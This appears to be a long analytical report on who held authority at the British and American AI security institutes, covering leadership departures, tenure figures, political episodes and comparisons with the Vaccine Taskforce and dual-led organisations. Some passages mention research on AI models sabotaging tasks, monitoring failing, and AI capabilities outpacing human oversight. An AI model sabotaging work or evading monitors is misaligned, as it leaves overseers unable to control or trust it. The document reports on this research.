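De Zoete and Burnikell stated as fact that companies were using AI to build their next models, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement.

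Their main warning was just as cautious. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is a good reason to worry about relying on those techniques, though it is a weaker claim than saying they will fail.

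Near the end, in a passage that Self quoted, De Zoete and Burnikell gave the best argument for acting despite the uncertainty. They wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only once the acceleration was under way. If they are right, a government that waits for proof will start too late. But the same reasoning could justify expensive precautions against almost any fast-moving danger, so the argument also needs evidence that this particular danger is plausible. The figures on automated research and failed monitoring were presumably meant to provide that evidence.

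The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a background paper published the same day, said that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also said there were reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

#### How Burnham used it

Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to MPs, according to the transcript Byrne published, but the Prime Minister's Office left them out of its press release. In the release, Burnham said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", a stronger claim than his advisers had made. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought the institute more confident than it was, though a prime minister may reasonably turn cautious advice into a clear message.

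The letter was only one of Burnham's sources. He told the committee that some people in the AI companies had themselves said that intervention was needed. Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies directly. These companies therefore have a route to the prime minister that neither the institute's scientists nor its directors control.

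Downing Street probably helped to plan the letter. It arrived the day before a scheduled hearing, and a press release and a technical primer were ready within a day. Burnham also said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. This suggests that the directors were contributing to a public announcement at least as much as giving private advice, though it would not make the findings less sincere.

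#### What the government did next

Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four principles:

- People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

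He suggested to MPs that some of the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. During its own G20 presidency, Britain will try to turn the principles into an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

The press release also included £500 million that the latest Budget had already provided for testing AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Another measure, a review of government departments' cyber security, followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham said seemed to have involved AI tools.

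The letter brought the institute more work and much more attention, but no immediate new authority over developers. None of these announcements lets it demand a model from them. Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them independent testing. He also promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover public services.

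### Elizabeth Kelly's access in Washington

Kelly had come to the American institute from President Biden's economic policy staff and probably still knew many people in the White House. Her duties included coordination across government, which gave her an official reason to speak to the White House and to the office of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, although the director of NIST ranked between her and Raimondo.

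It is unclear how much she used this access, because there does not seem to be a detailed public account of her meetings with Raimondo or her dealings with former White House colleagues. Her previous job is reasonable evidence that she could get a hearing, but it does not show that anybody followed her advice.

In Britain in 2025 and 2026, Leung, a technical chief, had direct access to the prime minister, while the director worked through the department. In the American institute, the director, Kelly, had the political connections, and no published document shows that Paul Christiano or Elham Tabassi had separate access to the White House. Kelly's connections were less durable than a formal reporting line, since Biden's staff left office in January 2025. She left the institute the following month.

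### The American decisions of mid-2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a little-known export control power to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the order at the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. The American institute is part of the same department and tests this kind of model, but it had no central role in the episode, according to 张's July article *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

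The government may have acted too quickly for the institute to run new tests. According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic a deadline of less than 90 minutes. Even if that is right, the institute could have tested the models earlier, and its results could have influenced the order. The institute would also have had several days or weeks to assess Anthropic's safety plan before Lutnick accepted it. It is not publicly known whether he asked it to.

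In July the White House created "Gold Eagle", a clearing house for information about software weaknesses, through an executive order. Officials named many agencies that would take part, including the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, but not the institute, according to a CNBC report that 张 cites.

This does not necessarily mean the institute was excluded. It is part of the Commerce Department, so it could contribute without being listed itself. Coordinating software repairs is also a different job from testing AI models, even though the models are now good at finding the flaws. The June order has a similar explanation, because another part of the Commerce Department runs export controls and the institute has no power to issue such an order.

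The article's account of the institute being pushed aside is plausible but unproven. The article gives no source for its statement about the institute's role in June. It also says that David Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, led the institute before Collin Burns, which probably confuses two different jobs.

The institute's instability may have mattered as much as any decision to exclude it. Chris Fall had been director for only about two months when the department issued the June order, and he resigned in July. A new director with few established relationships is easy to leave out of an urgent decision. Some people in the industry were also looking elsewhere for technical judgement. After the government lifted the order, Hassabis called for an independent, industry-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Much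 of its work would overlap with the institute's mandate.

The institute kept its technical work, including the July assessment of Kimi K3, so it was reportedly excluded from political decisions but not from testing. It may also have become closer to the White House since then, if its staff now report informally to an office there, as the Associated Press's sources suggested. This arrangement could bring their findings closer to the president's advisers, but it would bypass Lutnick and Arvind Raman, who are formally responsible for the institute.

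## What happened when a technical chief or a director left

At least eight people had left leading posts at the two institutes by the end of September 2026. Their departures help show who held authority. If work stops when a leader leaves, that leader was probably deciding something important. If it continues, other people either already had the power or took it over quickly. But research takes months to finish, so an institute can keep publishing a scientist's projects long after the scientist has left.

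| Leader | Post | Left | Replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | American director | February 2025 | name not established | unknown |
| Oliver Ilott | British director | August 2025 | Adam Beaumont, interim | about a month |
| Collin Burns | American director | April 2026 | Chris Fall | none |
| Yarin Gal | British research director | by June 2026 | Christopher Summerfield already had the same title | none |
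| Geoffrey Irving | British chief scientist | mid-2026 | no announced successor | several months so far |
| Chris Fall | American director | July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | over four months so far without a permanent director |
| Adam Beaumont | British interim director | August 2026 | Henry de Zoete | none apparent |
| Jade Leung | British chief technology officer | end of September 2026 | no announced successor | two months so far |

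The British government filled the director's post quickly both times, but it has not announced a new chief scientist or chief technology officer. The main reason for the delay is probably a shortage of suitable candidates, since the institute wanted a leading scientist and in June 2026 was offering up to £240,000 for a chief research officer. Another possible reason is that a directorate needs somebody to answer for its staff and budget, whereas a chief scientist's influence depends more on the person than the post.

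### Two changes of director in Britain

Ilott kept much of his authority when he was promoted to interim director general in August 2025, because his new job covered the institute. Transformer reported that his successor, Beaumont, had joined "last month". Hersey dated the news to 24 October, so Beaumont probably started in September, nearer one month than two after Ilott's promotion. The institute confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after Transformer asked about it.

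The ministers overseeing the institute changed at about the same time. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. In September, while the British institute's director was still new, the British and American governments agreed to deepen the partnership between their institutes, partly by exchanging staff.

The Alignment Project's funding had nearly doubled by February 2026, and the institute was still studying sabotage by AI models that April. This gives little support to Hersey's view that choosing an intelligence official was a step towards security and away from safety. Beaumont either agreed with the scientists about loss of control or left decisions about such research to them.

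Beaumont's departure looks planned. He was interim director from the start, and the institute advertised for a director in June, before Andy Burnham became prime minister. When de Zoete arrived in August, Beaumont went back to GCHQ, and UKTN reported that the institute thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth". It is unclear whether de Zoete went through the advertised competition.

De Zoete was an unusual outsider. According to *Henry de Zoete*, an Oxford Martin School profile from his time as a visiting fellow, he led the work of setting up the institute and was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024. He had also been a special adviser, a type of political appointee, in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013. The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, so it was a Labour government that later chose a Conservative prime minister's former adviser to run the institute.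 British ministers may see the directorship as less partisan than their American counterparts do, although one appointment is weak evidence.

### The research directors

Gal, Summerfield and Irving were all research directors in 2024, so Summerfield did not exactly succeed Gal. By June 2026, AISI's *About* page listed Summerfield as research director and Irving as chief scientist, and no longer included Gal among the leaders. The institute does not seem to have announced when or why Gal left, or who took over his work. He was an Oxford academic, so he may have returned to the university full time.

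This departure is the least revealing. The institute had several research directors, so it could lose one without leaving an obvious gap, and nothing it published afterwards suggests that a project ended when Gal left.

### Geoffrey Irving takes a research programme with him

Irving wrote in an essay, *Reflections on AISI*, that he was leaving "for family reasons" to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He had mixed feelings about going and planned to stay on as an adviser to the institute. He also invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job".

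The rest of the essay suggests that Irving's family reasons for leaving were probably not a cover for a quarrel. He called the institute his favourite job so far. He thought friction with the rest of government had lessened in many ways, because officials tended to give more freedom to people who had used earlier freedom to get results.

Irving had also changed his mind about where safety research should happen. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have better access to the most advanced models. He later called this a "bad take". He wrote that some experiments do need that access, but that companies had settled on a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink. He moved to California for his family, and this change of mind helps explain why he founded a nonprofit there instead of rejoining a company.

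The essay is also the best public description of what the chief scientist did. Irving described the job mainly as advising on research and policy. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, about 20% concerned alignment and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. In his first few days he helped with the wording of the Seoul commitments, promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit. He helped start the safety case team but did not describe managing the many teams he later advised. This fits the evidence that the deputy directors controlled line management.

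Several members of the institute's alignment team went with Irving to the new organisation, which launched as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Its founders include Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the team, and four people from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More of the institute's alignment researchers were due to join. Irving's family reasons cannot explain why his colleagues left, so the new organisation itself must have attracted them.

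Resolution could offer them resources. It has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The remaining $108 million is more than the British institute's annual budget, although it may have to last several years. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch.

Resolution plans to work on the debate research that the institute's alignment team set out in May 2025. It will also pursue several other methods, because its founders do not think any single method is very likely to succeed.

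This is the clearest British case of research leaving with a technical chief. Ministers had put loss of control on the institute's list of subjects, and it still researches alignment. But the scientists had chosen the method, and several of them are now pursuing it elsewhere. In October the AI Security Institute was advertising for an alignment workstream lead to study the risks from AI agents and how to reduce them. That sounds more immediate than proving theorems about debate, but one vacancy does not show that the theoretical work has ended.

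The departures may also have affected the institute's grants. The alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a grant programme, and the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It has not said why.

Resolution could also make Irving harder to replace. It plans to hire a handful of research directors, who will report to Irving and have wide freedom over their areas. The institute was inviting interest in a research director post in October, and few people are qualified for either job. Resolution's founders admitted that they might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other organisations for the same people.

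### Jade Leung leaves the management line

The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that Leung would give up her two full-time posts at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Ilott leads. She had spent about three years at the institute.

As chief technology officer, Leung helped choose the deputy directors and may have managed some of them. A vice-chair presumably has no such powers, if the post is like Ian Hogarth's. She therefore lost most of her authority over staff but kept her access to senior people in government.

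By early December 2026 the institute had not publicly named anyone as chief scientist or chief technology officer. Both posts may be vacant, or the institute may have dropped the titles. The chief research officer post it advertised in June could have replaced both.

Nate Burnikell, a career official, may have taken on some of the work of two technical chiefs. He led the research teams until August, according to his UK government biography, and the November letter suggests that he is now director of research. No published document confirms that he has the chiefs' duties.

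Research continued without Irving and Leung. In October, the institute published its study of the Mythos 5 incident, and the November letter from de Zoete and Burnikell contained new test results. Some of this work probably began before Leung left, but the workstream leads and deputy directors could evidently finish it without her.

Three of the five leaders named on the institute's website in June had left those posts by October. The institute may find it harder to replace the two scientists' judgement about what to study next. Any effect on its choice of research would take longer to appear than a missed deadline.

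### Fourteen months without a known American director

Kelly left the American institute in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. The change of administration probably explains her departure, since she had come from President Biden's White House.

Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced when or why Paul Christiano and Elham Tabassi left the institute's technical leadership. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported only that the institute "has experienced departures". NIST staff reportedly objected to Christiano's appointment in 2024, but no public evidence links that dispute to his departure.

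It is also unclear who ran the institute between Kelly's departure and April 2026. In those 14 months the institute changed its agreements with outside researchers, received a new name and mission, and agreed to work more closely with its British counterpart. The Commerce Department and the White House could decide all of this without a prominent director, and NIST's managers could keep the staff at work. The gap in the public record suggests the director had less influence over the institute's political direction than the title implies.

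### Collin Burns's four days

The government appointed Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to the post in April 2026. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report that Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quoted. Officials worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

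The Commerce Department gave a milder account. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported that the department said it had decided to go in a different direction and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Mitchell wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department chose Fall. According to a note on the article, an earlier version had described Burns as leaving the institute, so there was some disagreement about whether he had ever properly joined.

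Both accounts could be partly true, since a new employee can start work before finishing the paperwork. They differ more seriously over who made the decision. The Post's version is more convincing, because the department had just chosen Burns and had no obvious reason of its own to change its mind within four days. The department's statement also did not deny that the White House was involved.

MeriTalk, also citing the Post, wrote that the removal came after the White House "realized" that Burns had worked for Anthropic. His career was publicly known, so the White House had probably not paid much attention to the appointment until he started. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his Anthropic ties. These reports may all depend on the Post's sources, so they don't necessarily confirm its account independently.

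If the Post's report was right, the White House could overrule the Commerce Department's choice of director even after the appointment. The department named Fall on the same Thursday, so the position was vacant only briefly. No research is known to have stopped, and Burns was not there long enough to start any.

### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had much more experience running government science than Burns did. He came to the post from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary, and had earlier been a vice-president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office.

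The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Neither Fall nor the department seems to have given a public reason. According to Bennet, a department official later said everyone had understood from the beginning that the appointment was interim. The department did not mention this in its April statement, which called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

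The official's account is still plausible. NIST's director, Raman, had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post when the resignation became public. The Senate had confirmed Raman only two weeks earlier, so the search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, if not before. But the department also had a reason to describe the appointment as temporary, because losing a second director in three months was embarrassing.

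Raman was already responsible for the institute as head of NIST. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that he would "continue to oversee" it while also serving as its acting director. This avoided a break in formal authority, but the institute's leader also had to run the whole of NIST.

Commerce officials expected to name a new director within weeks. On 8 November, 16 weeks after the resignation, the Associated Press found that the institute still had no permanent leader. The department appears not to have appointed one by early December.

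The institute went on testing models and drafting guidance. It published fewer reports on individual models, but Fall's departure cannot have caused that. On 26 June, more than three weeks before Fall resigned, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office about a reported order to stop publishing test results. He did not send the letter to Fall or to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He seems to have thought that the people who could explain the decision were in the White House.

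### Why American directors changed so often

The conflict with Anthropic explains Burns's removal well. The company had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time, even though the White House would not accept one of the company's former researchers as director.

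There was also a reasonable, nonpolitical objection to Burns, which was that ethics rules on recent employers might have required him to recuse himself from the institute's tests of Anthropic's models, some of its most important work. However, the Commerce Department must have known this when it chose him, and the Post's sources described a worry about Anthropic's fight with the administration.

None of this explains Fall's resignation, because he had not come from Anthropic. The weakness of the post is a better explanation. During his three months, the institute had a $10 million budget and no power to demand a model, and it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its findings. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump gave instructions on AI security to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency, as Budd noted.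 An experienced science manager might reasonably have decided there were better jobs. But Fall has not said this publicly, so it is a guess.

A weak post would also help explain the slow search for his successor. Anyone considering the job would know that Burns lasted four days and Fall three months. The best-qualified candidates tend to come from the leading AI companies, and Burns's removal must have made that background look like a risk.

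Fall may instead have left for personal reasons, or because he had never meant to stay. CSIS (2026) announced that he became a vice-president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 13 October. He could have been planning the move when he resigned, or have found the job afterwards. If his appointment really was temporary, his short stay is weak evidence about conditions at the institute.

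The three directors probably left for different reasons: Kelly because of a change of president, Burns because of Anthropic, and Fall because of a mix of a weak post and a temporary appointment. None of them had much protection. A post created by law with a fixed term would not have stopped Fall from resigning, but it could have made Burns harder to remove.

### Average time in post

These averages count only completed terms with a known start and end, in months.

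| Group | Completed terms | Working | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| British technical chiefs | Leung 36, Irving 26 | (36 + 26) ÷ 2 | 31 months |
| British directors | Ilott 21, Beaumont 11 | (21 + 11) ÷ 2 | 16 months |
| American technical chiefs | none with a known end date | not possible | unknown |
| American directors | Kelly 12, Burns 0.1, Fall 3 | (12 + 0.1 + 3) ÷ 3 | about 5 months |

Several of these figures depend on a choice of dates. Leung's term runs from her arrival in October 2023. If it ran only from spring 2024, when she was certainly chief technology officer, it would fall to about 29 months and the British technical average to about 28. Irving's term runs from his official start in April 2024 to about June 2026, when he left. Ilott's runs from the institute's launch in November 2023 and leaves out any time he spent at the taskforce. Burns was a technical researcher, but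 he is in the directors' row because he held the post of director.

The averages also exclude de Zoete, Summerfield and Raman, who do not appear to have left their posts, and Gal, Christiano and Tabassi, whose departure dates are unknown. Excluding people who are still serving can make the typical stay look too short. Summerfield, for example, has been at the institute since 2024.

Each row has only two or three people, so one person can change the average considerably. Without Burns, the American directors' average rises from 5 months to 7.5. If one unnamed person ran the American institute for the whole 14 months after Kelly left, the average is about 7 months, counting both that person and Burns.

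In the British figures, scientists appear to stay about twice as long as directors, but Ilott is the only director who has completed an ordinary term, because Beaumont was only an interim director. Beaumont and Ilott both stayed in government after leaving the post, and Ilott remained responsible for the institute for months, while Irving went to a nonprofit in California.

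## Evidence from other organisations led by an expert and an administrator

The two institutes have had too few leaders to show whether dividing authority between an expert and an administrator works, but other organisations have tried something similar. The closest to the British institute is the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines and was the government's stated model for the AI taskforce it announced in April 2023. Researchers have also studied hospitals run by doctors, arts organisations with two directors and companies with two chief executives.

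### The Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, proposed the taskforce in March 2020 because he feared that an overstretched health department would neglect vaccines. At first Alexandra Jones, a civil servant and director in the business department, ran it with a small team of officials. Vallance chaired a board of scientists and industry figures that only advised the team, meeting it by video every two weeks.

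This lasted about six weeks. Jones (2025), in *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones*, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the work had needed more leaders and "more embedded expertise". Kate Bingham, a biotech investor on the advisory board, was blunter. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) says the officials knew little about the drug industry or recent advances in vaccines, and had no close relationships with the companies.

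In May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, made Bingham chair of the taskforce. The cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, chose Nick Elliott as its director general. Elliott came from the Ministry of Defence but was not a lifelong official. He had served in the military and worked for Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks.

Bingham took the unpaid job on five conditions: a direct line to the prime minister, a base in the business department with quick decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term, and the right to approve all communications in advance. Her appointment letter largely granted them.

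#### How Bingham and Elliott divided the work

Bingham set the strategy and recruited the industry experts. Elliott recruited the leaders from government and made sure that the taskforce followed the law and the proper procedures. Bingham chaired the Steering Group, which set strategy and oversaw delivery, and Elliott chaired the Programme Board, which supervised that delivery for the government. Elliott reported to the department's permanent secretary. Bingham had a more powerful backer, but Elliott was the "senior responsible owner", the official who formally answers for a government programme.

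Experts and officials shared the work of buying vaccines. Clive Dix, a biotech executive who was Bingham's deputy, led the experts who picked the most promising of more than 190 candidates and outlined a deal with each company. The officials would have struggled to choose a vaccine without them. Madelaine McTernan, from a Treasury-owned body that handles complicated transactions, negotiated the contracts. Officials prepared the business cases, and Bingham could not buy a vaccine herself because a panel of four ministers had to approve every deal.

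#### What the reviews credited

The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* credits the mix of outside and civil service expertise, close work with manufacturers, fast decisions by the ministerial panel and regular attention from the prime minister. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, said the taskforce had worked with a clear strategy, according to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*.

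In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, praised the taskforce's "excellent work" but listed it as one of several causes, which also included decades of earlier research, an innovative regulator and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

The taskforce was also lucky, so its success is a poor test of its leadership. Its specialists had estimated that each vaccine had a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective. If those chances were independent, a portfolio of seven had only a 30% to 52% chance of containing at least one success. The regulator eventually approved all seven. Good selection must have helped, but whether a vaccine worked did not depend on how the taskforce divided authority.

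Speed is a better measure of what Bingham and Elliott achieved. Britain agreed to buy the Pfizer vaccine in July 2020, nearly four months before the European Union did. The United States signed two days after Britain. It had also paired an expert, the former drug company executive Moncef Slaoui, with an administrator, the army general Gustave Perna.

Senior officials seem to have considered the pair essential to the model. Vallance agreed, while planning an Antivirals Taskforce in early 2021, that it could be "led by an industry expert in partnership with a senior civil servant", according to Jones. In a closing argument to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a participant called the work on Covid treatments slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme. But the treatments programme was in a different department and had a lower priority, so its leadership may not explain the difference.

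#### What went wrong

The official reviews contain little criticism of how Bingham and Elliott shared the leadership. Bingham makes the sharpest criticisms, mostly of officials outside the taskforce. She had asked to approve all communications herself, but each interview or article needed separate permission from the press offices of the business department and Number 10, and permission often came too late. The Cabinet Office also blocked advertising for clinical trial volunteers after the taskforce had got approval for the cost.

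Before leaving in December 2020, Bingham and Dix helped write recommendations for the government. One, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has since published, was to create a permanent vaccines agency under an independent chair with industry experience. Elliott told Bingham that the business department would not agree to publish the document because it would look like government policy.

These recollections come from one side. Jones, who gave evidence for the department's successor, stressed how much officials had sped up their usual procedures. Officials also had good reason to keep some of those procedures, because the taskforce was spending billions of pounds on the advice of people with careers in the drug industry. After a review, the taskforce strengthened its management of conflicts of interest in November 2020.

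The partnership lasted about seven months. Bingham left in December 2020, and McTernan replaced Elliott the same month. Dix became interim chair but, as far as Bingham knows, never received an appointment letter. She said he had less authority and cooperation than she had, and that he resigned because of it. If she is right, much of her power came from Johnson's personal backing and did not pass to the next chair.

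Ministers could also undo the experts' choices. In September 2021 the government cancelled its contract for the Valneva vaccine, three weeks before the results of its final trial, according to Bingham. The regulator approved the vaccine the following April. By then Britain had plenty of other doses, so the cancellation did not leave people unprotected, but Bingham thought it damaged the government's relationship with industry.

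#### How far the comparison carries over

The Vaccine Taskforce had one urgent goal that anyone could check, and a £5.2 billion programme to pay for it. Vaccine companies wanted its orders, whereas the AI institutes have to persuade companies to let them look for faults in the companies' products, and have no comparable sums to offer in return. The institutes' work also has no natural end, so they cannot rely on an unpaid expert who will return to business after seven months.

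The British government copied only part of the Vaccine Taskforce's design in its AI safety institute. Like Kate Bingham, Ian Hogarth was an outside investor with direct access to the prime minister. But Bingham chaired the group that ran the work, while Hogarth's formal role was closer to an adviser's. Nobody at the American institute held a comparable post.

### Hospitals run by doctors

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined whether higher-ranked American hospitals were more likely to have a doctor in charge. It used the 2009 US News & World Report rankings for cancer, digestive disorders and heart care, taking the 100 highest-scoring hospitals in each field. This gave 300 entries, though some hospitals appeared in more than one field. Goodall identified each hospital's chief executive and counted anyone with a medical degree as a doctor.

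The magazine's quality score, out of 100, combines a hospital's resources (such as nurses and equipment), its patients' death rates, and its reputation among specialists. Cancer hospitals run by doctors averaged 31.6, against 23.6 for those run by managers. Across the three fields, having a doctor in charge was associated with a score 8 to 9 points higher, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

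A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), and the number of beds did not explain it. Even so, the type of leader accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the cancer scores.

The data come from a single year, so they cannot show that doctors make hospitals better. As Goodall acknowledged, top hospitals may be more likely to seek out doctors as leaders. The reputation part of the score might also favour hospitals led by eminent doctors.

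Michael Tasi, Aneesh Keswani and Kevin Bozic found a similar pattern in 2019 among the 115 largest American hospitals. Those run by doctors had higher quality ratings, but their profit margins were no different. This study also compared hospitals with one another and did not examine what happened when a doctor replaced a manager.

Goodall suggested that experts make better decisions because they understand an organisation's main work, and that their credibility may attract talented staff. The second explanation fits the British institute, where Hogarth used the names of its senior scientists to recruit others.

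On their own, Goodall's findings favour making a scientist the director rather than pairing one with an official. But much of a government director's job is getting money, access to models and ministers' attention, and a research career is poor preparation for that. Government directors are also more exposed to politics than hospital chief executives. Collin Burns had the technical background that Goodall's findings favour, but the White House reportedly pushed him out of the American institute after four days.

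### Arts organisations with two directors

Theatres and orchestras often divide the top job much as the British institute does. An artistic director chooses the programme, and an administrative director raises the money and balances the budget. Both usually answer to a board.

Wendy Reid and Rekha Karambayya studied eight such pairs in Canadian performing arts organisations for *Impact of dual executive leadership dynamics in creative organizations* (2009). They distinguished between disagreements about the work, disagreements about who should do what, and personal hostility. They also looked at whether the two leaders kept a conflict between themselves or let it spread to other people, which could affect how the whole organisation worked.

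Eight case studies can show how a quarrel spreads through an organisation, but not how often pairs of leaders fail or whether a single leader would have done better.

The arts pairs resemble the institutes' leaders more than the hospital chief executives do, because neither director can do the other's job. A scientist and an official could easily have the same three kinds of conflict over a test that is running late. The main difference is in who oversees them. An arts board is responsible for one organisation, and would normally dismiss a director over that organisation's problems. A minister can remove either leader of an institute for reasons unrelated to the institute, such as a dispute with the leader's former employer, even if the two leaders work well together.

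### Companies with two chief executives

In *Who's in Charge Here?* (2015), Ryan Krause, Richard Priem and Leonard Love examined 71 pairs of co-chief executives at American public companies. Companies tended to perform better as the gap in power between the two leaders grew, but performance fell when the gap became very large.

One plausible explanation is that equal leaders can block each other and leave staff unsure whom to follow. If one leader dominates completely, the company loses most of the benefit of having the other.

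This is also a correlation. Companies often appoint two chief executives for unusual reasons, such as a merger or a shared family business, and those reasons may affect performance too. A company may also give one leader more power because it is in trouble.

Later evidence on whether companies should have two chief executives is more favourable. In a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, Marc Feigen, Michael Jenkins and Anton Warendh reported that 87 companies with co-chief executives returned an average of 9.5% a year to shareholders, compared with 6.9% for the relevant market indexes. Successful companies may have been freer to experiment with their leadership, so this does not show that a second chief executive caused the higher returns.

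The British institute's June 2026 plan for two "equal co-leaders" looks risky in light of the 2015 study. The leaders might not have been equal in practice, since the scientist would have earned much more.

Equality between the two leaders could also be safer in government than in a company. A company board meets only occasionally and leaves most decisions to the chief executives, but the institute's leaders have a director general, a permanent secretary and a minister above them, any of whom can settle an argument. But each leader can appeal to these superiors, and the one with better access may win whether or not they are right. Jade Leung had that advantage over the institute's director when she was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser.

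### Conditions that can be checked

None of this research tested a government AI institute, and the Vaccine Taskforce evidence comes from a single success in an emergency. The conditions below are therefore reasonable things to look for, not proven rules, and some are inferences from what the sources describe.

| Condition | Basis | What to check at an institute |
|---|---|---|
| At least one leader has done the technical work | Goodall | whether a leader with real authority has a research record in AI |
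| The expert helps to make decisions and does not only advise | Jones | whether the technical chief belongs to the group that sets strategy and recommends spending |
| Each leader has a written mandate | Bingham | whether an appointment letter or list of duties says who decides what |
| Somebody above the pair decides quickly | UK government | who settles disputes and approves spending, and how long it takes |
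| One leader has somewhat more power, but does not dominate | Krause, Priem and Love | who controls staff and money, and who has better access to ministers |
| The leaders contain their disagreements | Reid and Karambayya | whether staff have resigned, leaked or taken sides over a dispute between them |
| A successor gets the same authority | Bingham | whether the next holder has the same duties, reporting line and support |
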